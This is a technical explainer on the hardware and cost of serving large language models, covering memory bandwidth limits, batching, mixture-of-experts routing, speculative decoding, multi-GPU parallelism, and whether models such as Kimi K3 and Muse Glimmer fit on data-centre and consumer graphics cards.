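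| Processor | Ridge point at 16 bits (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|
| Desktop CPU | 20 |
| V100 GPU | 139 |
| A100 GPU | 153 |
| H200 GPU | 206 |
| B200 GPU | 281 |
| Rubin GPU (2026) | 182 |

With one K3 user, a B200 can therefore use about 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity. Processing the 100,000-token prompt, by contrast, takes about 18,000 FLOP per byte read if the software reads the weights only once.

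From the V100 to the B200, arithmetic speed rose 18-fold and bandwidth almost ninefold, so the ridge point only doubled. Rubin's ridge point is lower than the B200's because NVIDIA increased bandwidth more than 16-bit arithmetic speed.

### Sharing the weight reads among users

A server can raise the intensity of decode by processing several users' tokens in the same pass. It reads each weight once and multiplies it with every user's numbers. Erdil gives the time per pass for a dense model with short texts as whichever of these is longer:

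**reading: bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth**

**arithmetic: 2 FLOP × parameters × users ÷ FLOP per second**

Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time when the number of users is the ridge point times the bytes per weight, divided by two. For 16-bit weights, that is 281 users on a B200 or 182 on a Rubin GPU. Adding users up to this point lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down. Adding more users slows everyone's text and leaves the cost per token the same.

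In practice, the key-value cache limits the gains from batching before arithmetic does. When Llama 3 70B runs at 16 bits on one Rubin GPU with 4,000 tokens of text per user, each user's cache adds 1.3 GB to the 140 GB of weights that the GPU has to read per pass.

| Users | Read per pass | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 GB | 156 | 156 |
| 16 | 161 GB | 137 | 2,190 |
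| 64 | 223 GB | 99 | 6,310 |
| 113 | 287 GB | 77 | 8,660 |

At 113 users, the GPU's 288 GB of memory is full, well before arithmetic becomes the limit. Each user gets half the speed that a single user would, but the GPU produces 56 times as much text. These figures are theoretical ceilings that leave no room for activations or software. With 128,000 tokens per user, only three users would fit, and the GPU would produce about 250 tokens per second in total.

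### Why mixtures of experts gain more slowly

In a dense model, 16 users need exactly the same weights as one. In a mixture of experts, the router sends their tokens to different experts, so the server has to read more weights as users join. If K3's router chose 16 of a layer's 896 experts at random for each token, the share that at least one token uses would be:

**1 − (1 − 16/896)^(number of tokens)**

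The next table applies this to a pass with one token per user, leaving out the caches. The last column gives the maximum speed on eight GPUs with a combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB per second.

| Users | Experts used | Weights read per pass | Read per token | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 137 GB | 137 GB | 470 |
| 16 | 25% | 473 GB | 30 GB | 135 |
| 64 | 68% | 1,101 GB | 17 GB | 58 |
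| 256 | 99% | 1,543 GB | 6.0 GB | 41 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,557 GB | 1.5 GB | 41 |

When a mixture-of-experts model serves 16 users at once, the server reads a little over a fifth as much weight data per token as it does for one user, compared with a sixteenth for a dense model. The full benefit comes only after about 256 users, when the server is already reading nearly every expert and another user adds almost no weights. By then, the maximum speed for each user is less than a tenth of what a single user could get.

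In practice, users with similar texts probably share more experts, which reduces the amount of weights read from memory. However, the whole batch has to wait for the busiest expert. Davies and colleagues found that even with random choices, the busiest expert in a DeepSeek-V3 batch of 64 gets three times as many tokens as the average one.

Bandwidth also remains the limit up to much larger batch sizes. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* multiplies the ridge point by the number of experts and divides by the number used per token to find the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit in the experts. For K3 on B200s with 16-bit weights, that is 281 × 896/16, or about 15,700 users. Storing the experts at 4.25 bits lowers the threshold to about 4,200 users if the arithmetic still runs at the 16-bit rate. The fixed-size KDA tables for 4,200 users would take 1.8 TB, more than K3's weights,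 so an eight-GPU server could not hold that batch.

### Batches with long texts

As texts get longer, reading and processing the cache takes up a larger share of each pass. How this affects arithmetic intensity depends on the type of attention. Davies and colleagues used LIMINAL to calculate the arithmetic intensity of decode for 32 users, with 8-bit weights and cache.

| Text per user | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
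|---|---|---|---|
| 1K tokens | 59.3 | 62.8 | 7.7 |
| 4K | 51.6 | 61.0 | 10.1 |
| 32K | 29.5 | 50.9 | 30.6 |
| 128K | 20.3 | 40.6 | 89.8 |

At short context lengths, the dense Llama models come close to 64 FLOP per byte, which is 2 FLOP for each of the 32 users. DeepSeek-V3 starts much lower because each expert processes only about one of the 32 tokens. Its figure is probably somewhat too low, since LIMINAL counts every expert as read in every pass, but 32 tokens would use only about 64% of them.

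For long texts, attention determines arithmetic intensity. In Llama 3.1 405B, 16 query heads share each key and value, and each head performs 2 FLOP per cached number. At one byte per number, this is 32 FLOP per byte, so the model's intensity falls toward 32 as texts grow. In DeepSeek-V3, each of the 128 heads uses the same latent twice, for scores and for values, so intensity rises toward 512 FLOP per byte, again at one byte per number. The same calculation gives about 190 for K3, which has 96 heads and a 16-bit cache.

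Davies and colleagues conclude that bandwidth will continue to limit decode. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* argues that models like DeepSeek's can run near the ridge point and therefore no longer need special hardware for attention. The two papers disagree mostly about batch size. All the values in the table are far below 560, the 8-bit ridge point of the chip that Davies and colleagues modelled, and bandwidth would limit a service with 32 users on any of these models. The second paper considers much larger batches, spread over many GPUs. Davies and colleagues also found that arithmetic limited DeepSeek-V3 in a few cases with large batches and short texts.

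### Speculative decoding

Batching does nothing for a single user who wants faster answers. Speculative decoding does, by checking several tokens in one pass. With DSpark, the method that both vLLM and SGLang offer for K3, it works as follows:

1. A small draft model proposes the next seven tokens.
2. K3 processes these tokens together with the last confirmed one, as it would process a short prompt. This gives its own probabilities at all eight positions.
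3. The program goes through the draft in order and keeps tokens until K3's probabilities lead it to reject one.
4. K3's probabilities supply a replacement for the rejected token, or an eighth token if the whole draft was right.
5. The draft model continues from there.

Every pass produces at least one token. A correct implementation doesn't change the quality of the text, because K3 checks every drafted token before accepting it. DSpark's draft model uses K3's intermediate results and proposes all seven tokens in parallel, so drafting takes little time.

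| Source and software | Without speculation | With speculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, SGLang | 113 tokens/s | about 423 tokens/s | 3.8× |
| vLLM | 118 tokens/s | 370 tokens/s | 3.1× |
| OpenZeka, vLLM | 101 tokens/s | 188 tokens/s | 1.9× |
| OpenZeka, SGLang | 83 tokens/s | 130 tokens/s | 1.6× |

The two highest results come from teams that trained their own draft models and tuned the software for this purpose. OpenZeka's results are probably closer to what an ordinary operator would have got in July 2026.

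The number of tokens per pass also depends heavily on the text. vLLM obtained an average of 4.73 for code and other predictable text, and 2.61 for creative writing. LMSYS reports about 5.0 for mathematics problems and 2.7 for chat. To reach 423 tokens per second, K3 must have produced at least 3.8 tokens per pass, so LMSYS presumably measured that speed on text more predictable than chat. At 2.7 tokens per pass, the same system would write at most about 300 tokens per second.

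### When speculation helps less

Checking eight tokens at once adds almost no time for a single user on a fast server, because small delays between layers take up most of the pass. On a machine limited by memory bandwidth, the pass takes 2.2 times as long as it does for one token. Eight tokens use about 13% of K3's experts in a layer, against 1.8% for one, so the pass reads 305 GB instead of 137 GB. At 2.7 tokens per pass, the gain would be only about 20%, though predictable text at 4.7 tokens per pass would still run about twice as fast. Neighbouring tokens may share more experts than random routing implies, which would make the gains somewhat larger.

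On a busy server, rejected tokens take up capacity that other users need. With 256 users, each pass checks 2,048 positions, eight for each user. Eight B200s running at their rated 16-bit speed would need about 24 milliseconds for the arithmetic, the same time they need to read all of K3's weights. In chat, more than five of every eight positions would be wasted. OpenZeka found that speculative decoding became a bottleneck at high load.

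LMSYS reduces the waste by checking only the tokens that are likely to be accepted. The draft model estimates each token's chance of acceptance, and the server weighs it against the measured time needed to check one more token at the current load. That time rises in steps, so several extra tokens may add almost nothing until one more makes the GPU start another round of work. At 256 users, this selection raised total output by 68% for chat and 24% for mathematics, compared with checking every draft in full. With up to eight users, it made no difference or slowed generation slightly.

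According to SGLang's documentation, the gain also shrinks as prompts get longer. This is partly because speculation speeds up writing the answer but not processing the prompt. If a 100,000-token prompt takes 3.2 seconds to process, a 500-token answer at 113 tokens per second brings the total to 7.6 seconds. At 423 tokens per second, the total is 4.4 seconds, so the user gets the complete answer only 1.7 times as fast. The documentation also includes speeds with speculation for a server with eight B300s, but these assume 4.5 tokens per pass, so they don't show how well the draft model performs on real text.

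## Servers and racks: splitting one model across many accelerators

Kimi K3's weights take up 1,561 GB, and NVIDIA's largest accelerators have 288 GB of memory each, so one copy of the model needs at least six of them. The accelerators have to exchange intermediate results for every token. An operator can split every layer across the accelerators, give each accelerator a group of layers, or give each one some of the experts. The choice determines how often the accelerators communicate and how fast the links between them have to be.

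### Links inside and between servers

The GPUs in an NVIDIA server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection. Data going to another server has to pass through a network card, which is much slower. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, describes a server with eight H200 GPUs. Each GPU has 900 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth, or 450 GB in each direction. A network card carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, so NVLink is nine times as fast. Both figures are twice as high for the newer B300 GPUs in Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025), so the ratio is the same.

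NVIDIA's racks extend NVLink to 72 GPUs, which is the main difference between a rack and nine separate servers when splitting a model. In NVIDIA's deployment guide for K3, for example, one copy of the model runs on 16 GPUs in four of a rack's machines, and all the traffic stays on NVLink.

### Tensor parallelism: a slice of every layer

In tensor parallelism, each accelerator holds a slice of every layer's weights. In a group of eight GPUs, all of them work on the same token at the same time, and each computes a partial result from its slice. The GPUs then add up the partial results and share the sum, in an operation called an all-reduce. The next step can't start until the all-reduce is finished.

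K3 needs at least two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the experts, or 186 per token. For a single user the amount of data is tiny, since each sum is a list of 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB. The fixed delays matter much more. Erdil derives this approximation for one all-reduce from the source code of NVIDIA's communication library:

**6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (GPUs per server − 1) + 10 µs × log₂(number of servers)**

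| Arrangement | One all-reduce | 186 all-reduces |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs in one server | 15 µs | 2.8 ms |
| 16 GPUs in two servers | 25 µs | 4.7 ms |
| 32 GPUs in four servers | 35 µs | 6.5 ms |

Reading the weights for one K3 token takes 2.1 milliseconds on eight B300s and 1.1 milliseconds on 16. A second server would therefore save about 1 millisecond of reading but add nearly 2 milliseconds of delay. vLLM and LMSYS wrote faster exchange routines for K3, so their delays should be shorter. A rack avoids the step between servers.

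With long prompts, the amount of data becomes a problem too. If eight GPUs process 8,192 tokens of a prompt together, each all-reduce covers 117 MB and requires each GPU to send about 205 MB. Over NVLink at 900 GB per second, all 186 all-reduces take about 42 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 95 milliseconds at the rated speed of eight B200s. Over network cards at 100 GB per second, the all-reduces would take 380 milliseconds, and the GPUs would be idle most of the time.

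An operator also can't choose any number of GPUs. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) notes that the number must divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its width of 7,168, which leaves only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

### Pipeline parallelism: a group of layers each

In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds several complete layers. K3's 93 layers could be split across eight GPUs, with about 12 layers on each. The first GPU runs a token through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. Each token needs only seven transfers, and in most models each transfer carries a single list of numbers. K3 sends more because its later layers also use stored outputs from earlier ones. With up to nine lists, a transfer is about 129 KB, which takes 2.6 microseconds at 50 GB per second, plus a short delay. Pipeline parallelism therefore tolerates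 slow links better than tensor parallelism does.

The disadvantage is that only one GPU at a time can work on a given user's next token. Each GPU reads its share of the 137 GB at 8 TB per second while the other seven wait, so reading all of it takes 17 milliseconds and the user gets at most 58 tokens per second. With tensor parallelism, the same eight GPUs could deliver up to 470. The idle GPUs can work for other users, but this doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

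Long prompts suit a pipeline much better, because the software can cut them into chunks. While the second GPU processes the first chunk, the first GPU starts on the next one. LMSYS tested this with 8,192-token prompts on eight GB300 GPUs and found that 91% of the handover time overlapped with computation. At high load, the pipeline processed up to about 1.7 times as many tokens as an arrangement that sliced attention and divided the experts. A pipeline of four stages with two GPUs each was no better than that arrangement, because it couldn't overlap its handovers with computation and still needed all-reduces within each pair. The eight-stage pipeline was slower only when there was a single request.

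Erdil, by contrast, argues that pipelines are rarely useful for inference on NVIDIA hardware, because an operator can run separate copies of the model, which don't have to communicate. This works for models that fit on a few GPUs. A single copy of K3 needs a whole server, so the operator has to split the model somehow, and LMSYS's measurements are the better guide for prefill.

### Expert parallelism: a share of the experts each

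In expert parallelism, each accelerator holds complete experts. Each layer has 896 experts, so each GPU holds 112 of them if there are eight GPUs, or 14 if there are 64. In each layer, the GPU that has a token sends the token's list of numbers to the GPUs that hold its 16 selected experts, and those GPUs send their results back.

Every layer with experts therefore needs two exchanges, in which any GPU may have to send data to any other. K3 first shrinks the list to 3,584 numbers, which halves the traffic. If all 16 experts are on different GPUs and the numbers take 16 bits, one token causes about 21 MB of traffic over the 92 layers. A GPU that handles 2,000 tokens per second would send 42 GB per second. That is 5% of a B300's NVLink bandwidth but 42% of the bandwidth of a 100 GB per second network card, before counting delays. According to vLLM, network bandwidth is the reason that large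 expert-parallel systems can be slow for each user.

Expert parallelism scales better than tensor parallelism. Erdil notes that traffic per token stops growing beyond about 16 GPUs, because each token goes to at most 16 experts. However, some experts are used more than others, which loads the GPUs unevenly. vLLM can reduce this imbalance by redistributing the experts among the GPUs.

Only the expert weights can be divided this way. The operator can slice the attention weights as in tensor parallelism, or put a complete copy of them on every GPU and have each GPU serve different users. Most large deployments of K3 combine methods.

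### What current servers and racks hold

The table compares the main machines with K3's 1,561 GB of weights.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Left after K3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 NVIDIA H100 | 640 GB | 26 TB/s | 921 GB too little |
| 8 NVIDIA H200 | 1,128 GB | 38 TB/s | 433 GB too little |
| 8 NVIDIA B200 | 1,536 GB | 64 TB/s | 25 GB too little |
| 8 NVIDIA B300 | 2,304 GB | 64 TB/s | 743 GB |
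| 8 AMD MI355X | 2,304 GB | 64 TB/s | 743 GB |
| 8 NVIDIA Rubin | 2,304 GB | 154 TB/s | 743 GB |
| 64 Google Ironwood TPUs | 12.3 TB | 472 TB/s | 10.7 TB |
| Rack of 72 GB300 | 20 TB | 576 TB/s | 18 TB |
| Rack of 72 Rubin | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 19 TB |

NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB of memory for the eight-B300 server, while Exxact (2025), a reseller, lists 2.3 TB. Both figures probably refer to the same amount of memory, because eight times 288 GB is 2.3 TB in decimal units and 2.1 in binary units. However, Supermicro labels the 288 GB as physical memory, so programs may not be able to use all of it.

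In August, NVIDIA's product page listed the memory bandwidth of Rubin GPUs as 22 TB per second, according to the cloud provider Spheron, the same as in the preliminary datasheet. By November, NVIDIA listed 19.2 TB per second, which lowers any speed ceiling based on the old figure by about 13%.

A server with eight B300 GPUs draws 14.5 to 15.1 kW, according to NVIDIA's datasheet (2025). NVIDIA publishes no power figure for the Rubin rack, but its plan for a 100 MW data centre includes 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That comes to 2.5 kW per GPU, or 180 kW for a 72-GPU rack, presumably including cooling and networking.

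Rental prices give a rough idea of cost. Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4-bit on a single 8xB300 Pod* lists eight B300s at $71.92 per hour, or about $630,000 a year. Hyperstack charged $64 per hour for 32 H100s, but that was a discounted rate for capacity it can take back at any time.

### The smallest machine that loads K3

K3 is 25 GB (1.6% of its size) too large for eight B200s, even before the cache and software take any memory. AMD's slightly smaller version would fit, but it would leave only about 4 GB free per GPU, which is too little for a working server. Eight B300s have enough memory, although vLLM's launch post describes K3 as barely fitting.

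vLLM's deployment recipe for K3 confirms eight GB300s as the minimum, or eight MI355X or MI350X accelerators from AMD, and recommends several servers for real traffic. It puts the memory requirement at 1,680 GB, an estimate from before the release that leaves some room above the actual file size. The launch post also supports 16 B200s, and the recipe includes a tested setup with 16 H200s.

| Setup | Total memory | Status |
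|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 or GB300 | 2.3 TB | vLLM's minimum |
| 8 MI355X or MI350X | 2.3 TB | vLLM's minimum for AMD |
| 16 H200 | 2.3 TB | Tested by vLLM |
| 16 B200 | 3.1 TB | Supported by vLLM |
| 32 H100 | 2.6 TB | Run by Hyperstack |
| 64 or more accelerators | 18.4 TB with B300s | Moonshot's recommendation |

Runpod loaded K3 on eight B300s with a context limit of 128,000 tokens and room for 16 simultaneous requests. Downloading the weights took 20 to 30 minutes, and starting the server took about another 30. Runpod suggests that one or even two of the GPUs might be unnecessary for shorter contexts. Six B300s have enough memory for the weights, but neither six nor seven divides both 96 and 7,168, so plain tensor parallelism would not work with either number of GPUs.

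Hyperstack's run is the most surprising, because it used older GPUs in four servers with only ordinary Ethernet between them. The system answered requests, used tools and read an image. Each server needed its own copy of the model file on disk. In memory, the weights took up 64 GB per GPU, or 2.05 TB in total, 31% more than the file. Hyperstack's log includes no explanation for the difference, but some tables probably had to be on every GPU.

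Hyperstack also claims the full million-token context. According to its log, the server accepted that setting, but the cache could hold only 140,352 tokens across all users, too few for a million-token prompt. The run shows that K3 can work without the newest GPUs or special networking, but does not show that it works well without them.

Smaller models need much less hardware. Kimi K2.6, with about 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits, runs on eight H200s in vLLM's recipe and four B200s in NVIDIA's deployment guide. QuantTrio's 965 GB version of K3 would also fit in the memory of eight H200s. A closed model with 10 trillion parameters stored in the same format as K3 would take up 5.6 TB and need at least 20 B300s, or about a quarter of a rack.

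### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

In its launch post, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them, because larger linked groups run the model more efficiently. Much of the efficiency gain comes from memory.

An operator with eight B300s has to split K3's attention weights across them. If each GPU held an eighth of the experts (181 GB) and a complete copy of everything else (114 GB), it would need 295 GB, more than it has. Splitting the attention weights leaves 93 GB per GPU for the cache, but each GPU then needs its own copy of the growing cache unless the software divides it by token position. With 64 GPUs, the experts take only 23 GB per GPU, so each GPU can hold all the other weights and still have 151 GB left for its own users' cache.

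This table shows how many users with 100,000 tokens each would fit, leaving out software overhead:

| Setup | Users in total | Users per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, cache copied to every GPU | 33 | 4 |
| 8 B300s, cache divided among the GPUs | 232 | 29 |
| 64 B300s, experts divided, separate users | About 3,000 | 47 |

The third setup has eight times the hardware of the others but serves 13 times as many users as the second and about 90 times as many as the first. Real numbers are lower. By this calculation, the first setup has room for 3.3 million tokens with the cache copied, but LMSYS got 1.5 million on eight GB300s.

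LMSYS also replayed real coding-agent sessions on those eight GPUs. When the cache was copied across the GPUs, output fell sharply at 16 simultaneous sessions because the active texts no longer fitted in GPU memory. When the cache was divided among them, the same GPUs handled 48 sessions and produced 541 tokens per second in total. A single server can therefore support a small team, but only if the cache is divided.

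### Erdil's model of speed and cost

A provider can make answers faster by using more GPUs per user, or make them cheaper by serving more users per GPU. Erdil's 2025 paper models this trade-off. The inputs are the model's dimensions, the length of the text, and the arithmetic speed, memory, bandwidth, link speeds and rental price of the GPUs. The time per token is:

**communication and start-up delays + the longer of reading time and arithmetic time**

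He assumes that GPUs reach 75% of their rated bandwidth and 70% of their rated arithmetic speed, and that they can't read weights while they communicate. The program tries many combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, excludes any that don't fit in memory, and finds the lowest cost for each speed.

An early, simplified version of the model shows why adding GPUs eventually slows a model down. It assumes four exchanges per layer, each with a delay of 2 µs × (√GPUs − 1), and full bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, the formula gives:

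| GPUs | Delays | Reading weights | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

The fastest setup has 26 GPUs. With more, the delays grow by more than the reading time shrinks.

The full model also includes network bandwidth, long texts and mixtures of experts. To predict which speed providers will choose, Erdil assumes that customers pay more for faster tokens. These are some of the results for H100s at $2 per hour, with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding:

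| Model | Tokens/s per user | Cost per million tokens | GPUs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

If cost didn't matter, DeepSeek-V3 could reach 215 tokens per second on 14 GPUs. Providers would choose a setup almost four times as large and about half as fast, because a mixture-of-experts model is cheap to run only when it serves many users at once.

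The model fits the available data from 2024 fairly well. It predicts that speed falls with the square root of a dense model's size. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, this gives 135 for the 70B model and 56 for the 405B model, which Erdil finds consistent with the leading providers on NVIDIA hardware. Google's older PaLM models, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, and the rule predicts 4, 11 and 33.

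The fit has some weak points. The fastest provider of Llama 3 70B was faster than Erdil's full model allows for ordinary decoding. He concludes that it must have used speculative decoding or something similar, which is plausible, but he has no direct evidence. He also chose the strength of customers' preference for speed so that the predictions would match what providers offered, so his statement that he did not adjust the model to fit the data is true of the cost curves but not of this preference.

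K3 provides a newer test of the simplified formula, which predicts 286 tokens per second for one user on eight GB300s and 303 on 16, a 6% increase. vLLM measured 111 and 118, also a 6% increase. The predicted speeds are far too high because the formula leaves out most of the small delays in K3's layers, so the close match between the increases is partly luck. Still, the formula correctly predicted that a second set of eight GPUs would hardly help a single user.

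By the same formula, the best number of GPUs is about 13 for a single K3 user and about 65 for hundreds of users, when each pass reads nearly all the experts. The larger number is close to Moonshot's recommendation, but the agreement is weak evidence for the formula, which assumes tensor parallelism and ignores the cache.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth, so the two interfere with each other when they run on the same GPUs. A 100,000-token prompt takes at least 1.6 seconds to process on eight B200s. If the server processed it all at once, text generation for every other user would pause for that long. Splitting the prompt into chunks avoids the pause but still slows generation for the other users.

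Large services often use separate groups of machines for the two stages of inference. One group processes the prompt (prefill) and sends the resulting cache to another, which writes the answer (decode). Each group can then use the arrangement that suits its work. LMSYS uses an eight-stage pipeline for K3's prefill and tensor parallelism for decode, with or without a divided cache. vLLM tested a setup with eight GPUs for prefill and 16 for decode.

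The transfer is fast if the cache is small. For a 100,000-token prompt, K3's cache is 3.2 GB, including the fixed-size tables, and takes 32 milliseconds to transfer at 100 GB per second. Llama 3.1 405B's cache would be 52 GB and take half a second. But K3's two kinds of cache make the software more complicated. The two groups may also store them in blocks of different sizes, and vLLM has to clear the unused ends of blocks so that data from earlier requests doesn't get into a new request.

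Separating prefill from decode raises the minimum size of a deployment because each group of accelerators needs its own copy of the weights. The smallest such setup for K3 in NVIDIA's deployment guide has 16 GB300s, eight for prefill and eight for decode. A larger one has 48 GB200s in three groups of 16, two for prefill and one for decode.

The right ratio of prefill to decode machines depends on the workload. Long prompts with short answers need more prefill machines, while long reasoning needs more decode machines. In LMSYS's tests, one prefill group feeding four decode groups gave each user more than 86 tokens per second. Two prefill groups feeding two decode groups were slower for each user but produced the highest total output.

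### Measured throughput per accelerator

LMSYS's figure of 2,633 tokens per second per GPU for K3 comes from that last setup. LMSYS calls it total throughput, which normally counts the tokens in both prompts and answers, and probably divides by all 32 GPUs. The post doesn't give the lengths of the prompts and answers. If they were 8,192 and 1,024 tokens, a common choice for such tests, only about 290 of the 2,633 tokens would belong to answers.

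The following figures are all for GB300 GPUs. vLLM (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V3, at 4 bits on two GPUs.

| Model and source | GPUs | Work | Tokens/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3, vLLM | 8 | One user, output only | 14 |
| K3, LMSYS | 8 | 48 coding agents, output only | 68 |
| K3, vLLM | Part or all of a 72-GPU rack | Many users | More than 2,000 |
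| K3, LMSYS | 32 | Many users, prompts and answers | 2,633 |
| DeepSeek-R1, vLLM | 2 | 2,000-token prompts, 1,000-token answers | 3,072 |
| DeepSeek-R1, vLLM | 2 | Prompts only | 22,476 |

Throughput per GPU varies by a factor of nearly 200 for K3 alone, so a figure means little without its conditions. The DeepSeek results come from short texts and a model with about a third of K3's active parameters, so they don't show that K3's software is inefficient.

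At Runpod's price for eight B300s, a single user who gets 111 tokens per second pays $180 per million output tokens. With LMSYS's 48 coding agents, the cost falls to about $37. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, plus a smaller amount for input. Someone who rents one server for K3 will therefore usually pay more than Moonshot's customers, unless the server is very busy or the work is mostly reading input.

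The large setup is far cheaper. At the same rental price per GPU, 2,633 tokens per second comes to $0.95 per million tokens, counting prompts and answers together. Moonshot would charge an average of $4.33 per million if prompts were eight times as long as answers and nothing was cached. The actual margin depends on hardware costs, idle time and the mix of work, but the gap is wide enough to explain why companies run frontier models on dozens of accelerators even though eight can hold the weights.

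## What fits on one consumer graphics card

The largest consumer graphics cards have 32 GB of memory, which in practice holds a model of about 30 to 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Kimi K3 has 70 to 90 times as many parameters. Models that fit on one card can write code, use tools and answer hard science questions, and they score fairly close to K3 on some tests.

### How many parameters fit

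Part of a card's memory is not available for weights. The hardware calculator on the model page *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* lists 22.3 GB of a 24 GB RTX 4090 as usable and reserves 2.5 GB for the software that runs the model. These figures are in binary units, since the calculator lists 35 billion 4-bit weights as 16.3 GB, which is 17.5 GB in decimal units. In decimal units, the card has 23.9 GB of usable memory and the software needs 2.7 GB. The same ratio gives about 16 and 32 GB of usable memory for the other two sizes of card.

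The cache also needs memory. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* lists a cache size of 64 KB per token (in binary units) for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, so 2 GB would hold about 30,000 tokens.

The calculator's 17.5 GB leaves out scales and higher-precision layers, so real files are larger. Stewart's *Open-Source LLM GPU Requirements 2026* lists 22 GB for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and 17 GB for one with 27 billion. Both work out to about 5 bits per weight. The following table uses 5 bits for "4-bit" files and 8.5 for "8-bit" ones, and subtracts 2.7 GB for software and 2 GB for the cache. Bandwidths and prices are Stewart's, from June 2026.

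| Card | Bandwidth | Price | Room for weights | Parameters at 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Ti, 16 GB | 896 GB/s | $749 | 11 GB | 18 billion | 11 billion |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 936 GB/s | About $800 used | 19 GB | 31 billion | 18 billion |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 | 27 GB | 44 billion | 26 billion |

The 44-billion-parameter limit in the last row leaves little room for long texts. At 131,072 tokens, Qwen3.6 27B needs 8.6 GB of cache, which leaves room for only 33 billion parameters on a 32 GB card. Many users also load a component for reading images or a small model for drafting tokens. A more realistic limit is therefore 30 to 40 billion parameters.

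People can fit somewhat more on a card by choosing software that uses less memory. The user described earlier, who ran out of memory on a 32 GB card with a 27-billion-parameter model, was using vLLM, which suits servers better than home machines. AtomicChat's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* reports 19.3 GB in use after llama.cpp loaded two files totalling 19.9 GB. Even if that reading is in binary units, which would make it about 20.7 GB, everything besides the two files, including a cache for 16,384 tokens, took less than 1 GB.

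### Muse Glimmer

Meta designed Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026, for this kind of hardware. It is a dense model with 29.6 billion parameters, about 1.8 billion of which are in the part that processes images. Meta trained it to imitate Muse Spark, a larger model available only through Meta's service.

The weights of Muse Glimmer 30B take 59 GB at 16 bits each. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* lists 64 GB of graphics memory as the target for this version, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends a data-centre GPU with 80 GB. Meta also offers two versions at around 4 bits per weight.

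| Version | Language model | With image reading and drafting model | Target card | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 56 GB | – | 64 GB | – |
| K-Quant-Dynamic | 19.7 GB | About 23 GB | 32 GB | 0.2% |
| K-Quant-17GB | 16.8 GB | About 20 GB | 24 GB | 1.0% |

The losses are averages over 15 benchmarks that Meta ran itself. They are plausible, since other researchers found losses of about one point at 4 bits, but the drop on one kind of task could be larger than the average.

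AtomicChat made its own compressed versions and measured how often each version's top-ranked next token matched the 16-bit model's on ordinary text in 30 languages.

| File size | Bits per weight | Same first choice | Card it fits, according to AtomicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.6 GB | 8.50 | 99.0% | 32 GB, without image reading |
| 19.1 GB | 5.47 | 96.3% | 24 GB |
| 16.0 GB | 4.58 | 94.6% | 24 GB, with image reading and drafting |
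| 12.2 GB | 3.51 | 90.0% | 16 GB |
| 9.3 GB | 2.67 | 79.7% | 12 GB |

The 4.58-bit version ranks a different token first at about one position in 18. Since Meta's similar version loses only 1% on benchmarks, most of these differences are probably harmless. The 9.3 GB version differs at one position in five, about as often as Unsloth's smallest version of K3.

Glimmer's small cache is the main reason it can handle long texts on a 24 GB card. It has 52 layers with only two key-value heads each, and three of every four layers keep only the last 2,048 tokens. The other 13 layers keep the whole text. With a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit values, the cache for 131,072 tokens is:

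**13 layers × 1,024 bytes × 131,072 tokens + 39 layers × 1,024 bytes × 2,048 tokens ≈ 1.8 GB**

Raschka gives 52 KB per token for Glimmer, which would come to 7.0 GB, but that figure counts all 52 layers as if they kept the whole text. His figure of 840 KB per token for Google's Gemma 4 31B is probably too high as well, because five of every six layers in that model also keep only recent tokens. Qwen3.6 27B is harder to fit at full length, where it needs 8.6 GB on top of its 17 GB of weights. A 24 GB card has room for those weights and about 64,000 tokens after the calculator's allowance for software.

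### Checking the speed

On an RTX 5090, Meta measured 74.9 tokens per second with the 16.8 GB version. The card can read 1,792 GB per second, so the ceiling is:

**1,792 ÷ 16.8 ≈ 107 tokens per second**

Meta's result is 70% of the ceiling, which is believable because Stewart describes 60 to 80% as typical for consumer cards. Other users may not reach it, however. AtomicChat ran its slightly smaller 16.0 GB version on the same type of card and got 39.6 tokens per second, or 35% of the ceiling. Both used llama.cpp, but AtomicChat used a different compression format and tested soon after llama.cpp added support for Glimmer, either of which might explain the gap.

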